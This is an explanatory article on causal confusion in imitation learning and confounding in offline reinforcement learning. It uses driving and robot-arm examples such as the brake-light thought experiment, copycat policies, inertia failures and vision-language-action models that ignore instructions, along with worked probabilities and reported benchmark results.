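# Causal confusion in imitation learning and confounding in offline reinforcement learning

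## Learning from recorded behaviour and what changes when the learner acts

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program, that already does it well. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Causal confusion occurs when the policy relies on something that correlated with the expert's actions in the recordings but did not cause them. Confounding is a related problem in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions work well from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. It occurs when something missing from the log influenced both the decisions and the results.

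The standard example of causal confusion comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Take two copies of the same neural network and train both to predict, from pictures taken behind the wheel, when a human driver brakes. Model A gets the whole picture, windscreen and dashboard. Model B gets the same picture with a mask over the dashboard. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road model B drives well and model A does not. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and model A has learned to brake only when that light is on. So the model with more information drives worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the give-away symptom. (They also call the fault "causal misidentification", and the two names mean the same thing.)

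The example is a thought experiment, but invented numbers can show how such a bad rule can look so good. Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames. The driver brakes 50 times, for 20 frames each time, and a pedestrian is in view in exactly those frames. The light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong on the first frame of each stop, when the light has not come on yet, and on the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes 100 wrong frames, so the rule is 99% accurate. But a car that follows it will never brake for anyone, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes.

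### What changes when the policy acts

Model A and model B were both trained by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning (fitting a function to examples with known answers) to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the recorded observation. The clone learns a function from the observation at some moment, X, to the expert's action, A, using the recorded pairs. Afterwards, the car takes whatever action the function returns.

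In most supervised learning, a spurious cue, an input that predicts the answer without influencing it, does little harm. A program that sorts holiday photographs has no effect on the next photograph, so a correlation that held in training will usually hold in use. Driving is different because each action affects the input to the next decision, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. The training record contains situations produced by the expert's braking, while the learned policy meets situations produced by its own. The resulting difference between the two sets of situations is called distribution shift.

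In the invented recording, the driver always brakes as soon as a pedestrian appears, so there are 50 frames with a pedestrian in view and the light off, one per stop. The clone's car will approach a pedestrian with the light off for many frames in a row, and the recording contains nothing like that. Its coverage, the extent to which a record contains the situations that the learned policy will meet, is poor for the situations in which the clone fails to brake. The rule can also make the car brake when it has no need to. If a passenger with a second pedal taps the brake once, the light comes on and the car never stops braking.

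An ordinary accuracy check may not reveal any of this. Engineers usually set aside part of the recordings and score the policy on it, but those frames come from the same driver, so the light still matches the pedal. This is an open-loop test, which scores a policy's predictions on recorded data. A closed-loop test lets the policy act, on a road or in a simulator, and scores what happens. The light-following rule scores 99% in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test it fails to brake for the first pedestrian and hits them.

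An open-loop test scores the policy on situations the expert produced, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations the policy itself brings about, a distinction drawn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems. Open-loop tests remain popular because they take few resources to run and anyone can repeat them. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they cannot measure whether errors accumulate or whether the policy can recover from one, because nothing the policy does can alter the next recorded frame. Open-loop tests may also penalise a safe manoeuvre because the expert chose a different one. Closed-loop tests do measure how the policy performs when its actions affect what happens next, which is what one wants to know, though their scores also depend on the details of the simulator and of the controller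 that turns plans into movements.

### Seeing and doing

It is tempting to say that model A mistook an effect for a cause and leave it there. A causal diagram makes the mistake more precise. This is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, and for the brake light two chains are enough:

- pedestrian a moment ago → braking a moment ago → light now
- pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → braking now

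The light and the braking are correlated because both chains start from the same variable, and there is no arrow from the light to the braking. A variable that influences two others is called a confounder, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. De Haan and colleagues draw a more general diagram in which the previous observation and the previous action are together the confounder, because they reason that anything in the present scene may be affected by what the expert just did.

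Suppose a mechanic disconnects the light from the pedal and wires it to a switch. Turning the switch on is an intervention, written do(light on). An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. In the diagram, the arrow into the light disappears and everything else stays the same. The driver still brakes for pedestrians, because the driver never used the light to decide when to brake.

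In the invented recording the light is on in 1,000 frames, and the driver is braking in 950 of them. Under the intervention the light is on all the time, and the driver still brakes in 1,000 frames out of 10,000:

P(brake | light on) = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

The first line describes frames in which the light happened to be on, most of which come from the middle of a stop. The second shows that the light has no effect on the driver. For a pedestrian, the two probabilities agree, because the driver would brake every time if someone pushed a dummy pedestrian into the road.

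Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a more everyday example. People who visit the doctor are much more likely to be ill than people who don't, so P(illness | visit) is high. But making someone visit the doctor does not make them ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) is no higher than P(illness). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call observing who visits "seeing" and making someone visit "doing". Learning from recordings of an expert involves only seeing.

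When the cloned policy drives, however, it is intervening. The light now comes on because of the clone's decisions, so its old connection with pedestrians is gone. De Haan and colleagues model all distribution shift this way, as an intervention on the observation X. A policy can withstand the shift if it has learned P(A | do(X)), which describes how the expert would act if someone set X from outside. If it has learned only P(A | X), whether it withstands the shift depends on which inputs it uses.

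### When the log includes rewards

Many records include results as well as actions. A hospital records which patients recovered, and a shop records what it sold at which price. If the results can be expressed as a number, called the reward, the learner doesn't need to copy the recorded actions. A policy's value is the total reward it is expected to collect, and offline reinforcement learning looks for a high-value policy using a fixed log, without new trials. The policy that produced the logged actions, often a human one, is called the behaviour policy. Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of one policy's value from data that another policy produced.

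Learning from recorded behaviour is appealing where trials are dangerous or slow, but somebody else made the recorded decisions, for reasons that may not be in the log. Schulte and Poupart argue that a program learning online, by trying actions itself, avoids this problem because it has access to everything that went into its choices, so nothing hidden from it can have influenced both its action and the reward. Offline, this holds only if the learner and the recorded agent work from the same observations. The first stage of training the Go program AlphaGo met this condition, because it used records of masters' games, and Go players can see the whole position on the board.

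A clinic is less obliging. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians choose between two treatments according to the patient's age, and privacy rules keep age out of the learner's view. Put age on a scale from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly along it. Everybody from 0.8 upwards gets treatment 0 and everybody younger gets treatment 1. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the cut-off is a little lower, say 0.3, so treatment 0 is the better one. The log gives the opposite impression:

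P(recovery | treatment 0) = 0, and P(recovery | treatment 1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%

P(recovery | do(treatment 0)) = 40%, and P(recovery | do(treatment 1)) = 30%

Nobody on treatment 0 recovered, because the physicians gave it only to patients who were too old to recover on either treatment. Age is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the recorded action and its outcome. A program that ranked the treatments by their recorded recovery rates would choose the worse one, even with data from ten times as many patients.

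### Three faults under one name

Model A and the clinic's log both involve a confounder and both lead to bad decisions, but their faults are different. A third fault, in which the expert saw something that the learner cannot, lies between them. The literature does not distinguish the three very well. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) criticise earlier work for mostly treating such causes of failure in isolation, and they offer one framework for several of them. Their own terminology is still somewhat loose, because they call the hazard that makes the driver brake a hidden confounder while acknowledging that the papers on causal confusion assume it is somewhere in the recorded observations.

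| Fault | What is in the record | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Everything the expert used, and a spurious cue besides | The clone brakes when the light on its own dashboard is on |
| The expert saw more | The expert's actions, without something the expert acted on | The human braked at the tail light of the car in front, and the log has only positions and speeds |
| Hidden confounding of actions and rewards | Actions and results, without a cause that they share | People brake more on icy roads and also crash more there, and the log leaves out the ice |

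In causal confusion proper, the pedestrian is visible in the image, and the learner could have used that information. The recording also includes the 100 frames in which the light and the pedestrian give conflicting cues, but these are very few, and a light that is always in the same corner of the image is probably easier to pick up than a person who might be anywhere. The expert's previous action is another cue of this sort. Since nothing is hidden from the learner, Spencer and colleagues deny that the fault is causal and attribute it to distribution shift. The problem persists, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe it as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

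The tail-light case, which Schulte and Poupart take from earlier work on imitation, resembles the dashboard case but is nearly its reverse, because the light did influence the expert and the learner cannot see it. Masking inputs cannot help, since the problem is a missing input. Spencer and colleagues are sceptical about the dashboard case, but they accept that a cause that really is unobserved would hurt a clone even with unlimited data. Sometimes the learner can infer what is missing from other inputs, or can do as well as the expert without it. The question of imitability is whether some policy computable from the record is guaranteed to match the expert's reward.

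Shao and colleagues give a commercial example. Airline staff set profit margins with seasonal patterns and outside events in mind, but the dataset records neither. Operating costs also affect the final prices, and the staff did not know those costs when they set the margins. A clone trained on the final prices therefore copies noise that played no part in the staff's decisions, which makes the example hard to fit into any three-way division.

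Hidden confounding of actions and rewards can mislead a learner when it estimates the effect of an action. The icy road example follows a case in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026), where unrecorded road or weather conditions affect both the decision to brake and the chance of an accident. Braking and accidents then occur together in the log, and an estimate that ignores the unrecorded conditions makes braking look dangerous. A policy cloned from the same drivers would not make that particular mistake, because cloning does not use the accident data.

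One missing variable can harm both imitation and value estimation, though. The tail light of the car in front influences whether the driver brakes, and it also helps predict a crash. If a log omits the tail light, a driver cloned from the log cannot tell when to brake, and someone who estimates values from the log may conclude that braking is a bad idea. Whether a variable is a hidden confounder also depends on who is learning. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a hockey player's injury affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The injury is not a hidden confounder for the player, who knows about it and learns from their own shots, but it is for a coach who learns from a log of the same shots.

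## Testing whether a policy repeats past actions instead of reacting

The most common spurious cue is probably the expert's previous action. Drivers seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so a driver's action a tenth of a second ago predicts the current one very well. A cloned policy that relies on this correlation shows copycat behaviour, meaning that it repeats the previous action instead of responding to the scene.

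*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. If the recording has 100 steps, with the brake on for the first 60 and the throttle on for the last 40, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets only step 61 wrong. It is 99% accurate, even though step 61 is the only step at which the driver reacted to anything. But when the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action. It begins with the brake on, so it keeps braking after the light turns green, and the car never moves.

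A policy can learn to repeat past actions even when they are not among its inputs. Engineers often feed a policy the last few camera frames, because a single frame does not show how fast the other cars are moving. If the view has not shifted between two frames, the car is standing still and the brake was probably on. Wen and colleagues therefore expect copycat behaviour when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the policy's inputs.

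One can check for these conditions by counting how often the expert's action changes and by training a small network to recover the previous action. Wen and colleagues ran a test similar to the second on a clone that controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their network recovered the previous action with a mean squared error of 0.00038 when given the clone's internal features and the current action. The error was about 13 times as large, 0.005, when it was given the current action alone. The clone had evidently kept a lot of information about what came before. But a policy can carry information without acting on it, so one has to look at its behaviour too.

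### Comparing prediction with performance

De Haan and colleagues tested for the symptom in the dashboard example, where driving gets worse with more information. They used MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One clone also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number among the inputs in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. They did not label this information for the learner. The other clone received random noise in place of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary game screen in the Atari games.

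All the clones eventually had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but they performed very differently in use. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the previous action approached the expert's reward, while the clones given it needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra symbol played worse even though it had the lower held-out loss.

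Clones will use the previous action when it is included in their input. De Haan and colleagues included it deliberately, but Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) saw the same problem with an input that an engineer might reasonably choose. They found it while testing something else in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. The clones saw the view from the front of the car and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the path the car had just taken. Wang and colleagues then let the clones drive at eight places that were not in the training data, and the game took over whenever a car was stuck for 30 seconds.

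The clone with history predicted the expert's held-out actions better but drove much worse. Its perplexity, which here means the average negative log-likelihood of those actions, was 0.834, against 0.989 without history (lower is better). Adding history reduced the average distance between interventions from 268.95 to 144.92 and raised collisions per 100 metres from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision rates have standard deviations of 5.72 with history and 2.55 without, so they would not be very convincing alone. But Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they turned the overhead view so that north was always at the top. History improved the perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 and reduced the distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70.

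They also tried adding a coarse road map, which made the driving somewhat worse and the perplexity very slightly worse. An input that worsens both may simply be unhelpful, but one that improves prediction while worsening driving is suspicious.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data. Wen and colleagues reject that explanation for results of this kind, because an overfitted policy would predict held-out demonstrations badly, and policies with history predict them well. The disagreement may be mostly about what "overfitting" means. The clone has learned a rule that works only in the situations an expert gets into, but it has not memorised particular frames.

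Comparing rewards with and without history can miss a copycat, because history is also useful. Wen and colleagues trained clones for six simulated robots and showed them the joints' positions but not their velocities. A policy can work out the velocities from two frames, and in five of the six tasks, clones with two frames earned more reward than clones with one. But the two-frame clones were also much more repetitive than the expert, which the rewards alone would not reveal.

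### The action predictability ratio

If a policy is a copycat, its actions should be easy to predict from its earlier actions, without any information about the scene. Some actions of a good driver are predictable in this way too, so the useful question is whether the policy is more predictable than the expert. To find out, let the policy act and record what it does. Train a small network to predict each action from the ones before it, and measure the network's error on recordings that it has not seen. Then do the same with the expert's recordings and divide:

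action predictability ratio = error on the expert's actions / error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's. The car that never leaves the traffic light is an extreme case. It always brakes, so the error in predicting its actions is zero and the ratio is infinite.

Wen and colleagues gave their network the nine previous actions. Their six robots come from a standard set of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and in all six the clone was more predictable than the expert. The table shows five of the tasks, with plain ratios calculated from the errors that they published. (In Reacher all rewards are negative, so −10 is better than −64.)

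| Task | Ratio for the clone | Clone's reward | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 565 | 4,963 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 293 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 592 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −64 | −10 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 820 | 1,336 |

Across the six tasks, clones with a higher ratio tended to do worse relative to the expert. Six tasks is a small sample, and Humanoid was hard for every method Wen and colleagues tried. But the way the clones failed fits the explanation. A Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement and stayed straight when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never began to move.

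Changing the policy while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. When Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to remove information about the previous action, the policies became less predictable and earned more reward in all six tasks. In Hopper, one of these policies had over ten times the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice as much reward. In Reacher and Walker2d, the ratio fell below 1, to about 0.5 and 0.8, so those policies were now less predictable than the expert.

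A ratio far below 1 can also be a fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the ratio for two kinds of policy on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark for robot arms. Regression policies, which learn to output one best-fitting action, had ratios above 1, much as the earlier results would suggest. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a series of actions, had ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.01. Their inputs included the last 16 time steps, but they made surprisingly little use of them. This matters when a robot has to remember what it has done, as in one of the paper's real-world tasks, where the robot has to deliver two scoops and needs the history to count them.

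The diffusion policies also performed worse with a long history than with almost none, so a comparison with and without history would make them look like copycats. An engineer who responded by removing information about past actions would probably make the fault worse. Torne and colleagues instead used past-token prediction, which trains the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the future ones. This brought the ratio close to the expert's.

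Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same predictor and scale. Torne and colleagues gave their predictor only one previous action, and Wen and colleagues plot the logarithm of the ratio, so the neutral value is 0 instead of 1. The ratio can also be misleading. If the expert's actions vary at random and the clone has learned their average, the clone will be smoother than the expert without copying its past actions. The random sampling in a diffusion policy might have the opposite effect. A policy could also be exactly as predictable as the expert while changing its actions at the wrong moments, because the calculation doesn't include the scene.

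### Cars that stop and do not start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the traffic-light failure in self-driving cars, which it calls the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so low speed is correlated with no acceleration. A cloned policy usually takes the car's speed as an input and needs it to judge when to brake or accelerate, but it may also learn that a stationary car should stay stationary. It then stops too often and has trouble setting off again.

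Codevilla and colleagues used NoCrash, a benchmark they built in the driving simulator CARLA, to look for policies that repeat past actions instead of reacting. The car must reach a destination within a time limit, and any collision above a fixed force ends the run as a failure. It drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. Their best cloned policy learned from 10 hours of driving by a program with access to the exact position of everything in the scene. In the training town and weather, it completed 97% of the runs in the empty town, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90%, 56% and 24%.

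Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before the time limit. These failures became more common with more training data. They argue that extra hours of recording mostly add more of the same simple behaviour, including waiting, and little variety. The effect is largest in the empty new town. When they increased the training data from 10 hours to 100, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%, and the success rate fell from 91% to 55%. Not all of these time-outs are necessarily due to inertia, since a car may also be slow or lost. In the familiar town, the extra data made almost no difference (time-outs went from 1.3% to 2.3%), so a test there would have missed the problem.

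Testing only one trained policy can also mislead. Codevilla and colleagues trained two clones that differed only in their random seed. One collided with other vehicles much more often, while the other often stopped for no good reason and ran out of time.

NoCrash also doesn't count driving through a red light as a failure unless the car hits something. The clone that completed 90% of its runs in the empty new town went through the lights on red 64% of the time. A car that ignores red lights has fewer chances to get stuck at them, so a low rate of inertia failures isn't always a sign of a better policy.

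We also can't tell why a car is stationary just by observing that it is. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same 8-second rule to a simple clone and a redesigned one. In the empty town, under training conditions, the simple clone had inertia failures in 17% of runs and the redesigned one in 1%. They then examined 50 episodes in which the redesigned policy still got stuck at traffic lights. For each episode, they took the part of the image the policy weighted most and looked up the most similar patches in the training data.

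In 77% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, those patches contained a reason to stop: a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. In these cases, the policy seems to have been reacting to a scene it had misperceived, not repeating its last action, so the remedy is better vision. The share of such failures may well be smaller for the simple clone, because the redesign had already removed most of the inertia failures before Cultrera and colleagues examined the rest.

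### Good scores without cameras

A car's speed indicates much about its last action and, in ordinary traffic, most of what it will do in the next few seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner could perform with little information besides speed. They used nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving that is popular for open-loop tests. The planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and the usual scores are the path's distance from the human driver's path and the share of proposed paths that hit something.

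Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, without camera input. Its inputs are the car's "ego status", meaning its speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". Its paths were 0.35 metres from the human's on average, and 0.37% of them led to a collision. VAD, a complete driving system that uses both cameras and ego status, scored 0.37 metres and 0.33%. Without ego status, VAD's error rose to 1.25 metres and its collision rate to 1.09%. This is partly because about 74% of the nuScenes dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually correct.

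A network without cameras may do well only because the test is easy. To see what VAD relied on, Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blanks. VAD could no longer detect anything around it, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras had contributed a little. When they kept the camera images and halved the speed reading instead, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

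The speed result is weaker evidence than it looks. Any planner needs the car's speed, and if the speedometer shows half the true value, even a perfect planner's predicted position will be off by metres after three seconds. The blank-camera result is much stronger evidence that the policy repeats past actions.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the proposed paths crossed the edge of the road. On this measure, the lack of cameras did hurt Ego-MLP, whose paths crossed the edge in 2.93% of cases, against 1.59% for UniAD, a complete system with cameras. But this score can also be good when the driving is not, because a car that barely moves rarely leaves the road. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, it proposed to stay almost where it was, and its rate fell to 1.23%, the lowest of all.

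A policy that repeats its past actions is less likely to score well in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop one. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested VAD on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA. VAD succeeded on 16.91% of the routes with the correct speed reading and on 3.45% with the reading set to zero. On NAVSIM, where the other traffic does not react to the car, its score dropped from 81.2 to 51.5. The speedometer objection applies here too, but the 16.91% success rate is worrying even though the speed reading was correct, because the same design came within 0.61 metres of the human's path on average in an open-loop test by Tang and colleagues.

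Other systems did better by the end of 2025, but not well. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report a mean success rate of 48.64% and a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive, which they describe as well above earlier methods. Their system learns mainly from lane centrelines and the predicted movements of other traffic, and less from the expert's exact path. They blame causal confusion for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. They may be right, but the success rate can't confirm it, because it counts failures caused by copying past actions the same as failures caused by poor vision. Telling the two apart requires changing an input, as Li and colleagues did with the blank images, and then letting the car drive the route again.

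## Testing whether a policy follows the camera view, background or other irrelevant cues

Besides the previous action, a policy can pick up spurious cues from anything in its input that differed between the expert's tasks, such as the camera's position or the colour of the tablecloth. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies that control robot arms using a camera image and a written instruction. When the instruction was "put the spoon on the towel", all three kept picking up a Coke can.

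The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings that different groups made separately. The spoon task is in one of its datasets and the coke can task is in another, so a policy can often infer the task from the look of the scene without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues reproduced the fault on a real arm with π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets. They gave it 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they instructed π0 to move the snack bag but used the left camera, the arm reached for the tissue bag.

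### Changing one factor at a time

The general test is to intervene on one factor in the policy's input, hold everything else fixed and see whether the policy's action changes. The tester first has to decide whether a competent expert would act differently after the change. An expert who is asked for the snack bag will pick it up whichever camera is on, so a policy that picks a different bag when the camera changes is using a spurious cue. If the instruction names the other bag instead and the policy still picks the same one, it isn't using the instruction.

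A policy can also fail because the change is unfamiliar. If someone moves the camera to a new position, the whole image shifts, and the robot may miss the bag without having learned any false rule. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem because π0's training data included both cameras and both instructions, and only the combination was new. The robot's behavior also helps identify the cause. A vision problem could explain why it missed the snack bag, but it is hard to see how one would lead it to deliver the tissue bag neatly.

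### How pooled datasets create the cue

Xing and colleagues use information theory to explain why pooling creates these cues. Let u be a factor that matters to the task, such as the object and its instruction, and v a factor that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. Entropy, H, is the average number of bits needed to specify a value, so a choice among eight equally likely objects has an entropy of 3 bits. Mutual information, I(u,v), is the number of bits learned about u by seeing v. The normalised version is 2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)), which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

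Now suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data. They have no objects or viewpoints in common, but within each laboratory u and v are independent. To specify an object from the pool, one needs 1 bit for the laboratory and then the average entropy within a laboratory:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2, and H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂)) / 2

Seeing the viewpoint reveals the laboratory, which is worth 1 bit. It reveals nothing more about the object, because the two are independent within the laboratory, so I(u,v) = 1. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the laboratories, then

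normalised mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

| Each laboratory's data | C | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One object, one viewpoint | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Two objects, two viewpoints | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| Eight objects, eight viewpoints | 12 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The objects and viewpoints in each row are equally likely. The first row is the experiment with the two bags, where the camera view predicts the task as well as the instruction does.

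More variety within each laboratory weakens the correlation, but I(u,v) is still 1 bit in every row, so one can always tell from the viewpoint which laboratory the data came from. Removing that bit requires the datasets to overlap. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound that falls to zero when the datasets overlap completely, but their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories use both cameras and both objects, but one uses the left camera 90% of the time and a banana 90% of the time, while the other uses the right camera and a watermelon just as often. The bound is then 0, but the normalised mutual information is about 0.32.

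The datasets in the real pool overlap very little. Of the pool's 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and most datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Images also differ more between datasets than instructions do, and Xing and colleagues suspect that this is why policies learn to use the scene first. They support this idea with an analysis of a linear model, but the evidence is only suggestive because a linear model is very different from a large neural network.

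### Breaking the link between task and viewpoint

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained three policies to put a bowl on a plate: π0, a smaller policy called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions. Half of the training data paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half used different positions and different angles. The test swapped the pairings. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if this was unclear, and 0 if it tried to do the right task, even if it failed.

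The policies never succeeded on the swapped pairings when the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut scores, and eventually the policies began to succeed. The scores fell before the success rates rose, so the policies stopped using the shortcut before they could do the task reliably. Adding bowl positions also helped, except with Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it received no instruction indicating what was relevant to the task.

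More variety can also hurt performance. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, which in effect split two datasets into ten. MiniVLA's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero.

The experiments on the real arm tested two ways of connecting the datasets. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The second used an image generator to show each recorded scene from the other camera's position.

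| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result with the third object is more surprising, because the extra demonstrations never showed the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. Demonstrations of one task from both sides seem to have been enough for π0.

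Swapping objects between recorded images also helped. The banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth in front of the left camera, and the watermelon on a bare table in front of the right one. Software cut out each fruit, filled in the background and pasted in the other fruit, which reduced the shortcut score on the real arm from 0.8 to 0.25. The experiments were small, with ten trials per condition. Xing and colleagues have not tried the remedies on all of Open X-Embodiment, and they do not know which cues policies trained on it use.

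### Robots that ignore the instruction

Vision-language-action models, such as π0, turn images and an instruction into movements. Many succeed on over 90% of LIBERO tasks, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In much of LIBERO, the scene also shows which task to do, so a policy may not need the instruction.

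In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the language instruction. The average success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor π0, which depended on the instruction much more. In one group of LIBERO tasks, every task uses the same scene, and all three models scored about 10% or less without instructions. So they can use language when nothing else distinguishes the tasks.

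Rewording the instruction is a weaker test of whether a policy uses it, because the right action stays the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors one at a time, including the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 37.2% with new starting poses and to 59.7% with new camera views, but only to 81.5% with reworded instructions. The smaller drop could mean that the policy interprets paraphrases correctly or that it makes little use of the instruction.

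Fei and colleagues changed the goal from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to keep picking up the soup. Zhou and colleagues found that a model made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". When they removed the bottle it was supposed to pick up, it grasped at the empty space.

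Fang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote new, feasible instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes and counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one:

| Model | Did the task in the instruction | Did the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The new tasks were unfamiliar, so some failures were to be expected, but being unable to do them doesn't explain why the robots so often completed the old task instead. In one group of scenes, Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the old task required. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

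Several remedies make the instruction count for more. *CAST* (2025) adds alternative instructions and matching actions to existing recordings, which doubled a model's success rate when there were distracting objects on the table. Fang and colleagues leave the model alone and compute two actions, one with the instruction and one from the images only. They then exaggerate the difference:

action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

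Setting ω above 1 strengthens the instruction's influence. Doing this with a separately trained vision-only model raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%, but π0.5 still did the old task 36.2% of the time.

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem causal confusion and uses a related method. It strengthens the part of the movement that the images alone don't account for and removes network features that seem to reflect only the scene. On a real arm in unfamiliar conditions, it succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 23.5% for π0.5. Those conditions included a chequered background that π0.5 couldn't handle, so the improvement isn't only in following instructions. The gain is less clear in simulation. CofactVLA has the highest total in the paper's LIBERO-Plus table, 69.1%, but the table leaves out the standard version of OpenVLA-OFT, which scored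 69.6% in Fei and colleagues' tests.

Training on varied data also helps. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, and its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came in tests with new camera views, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

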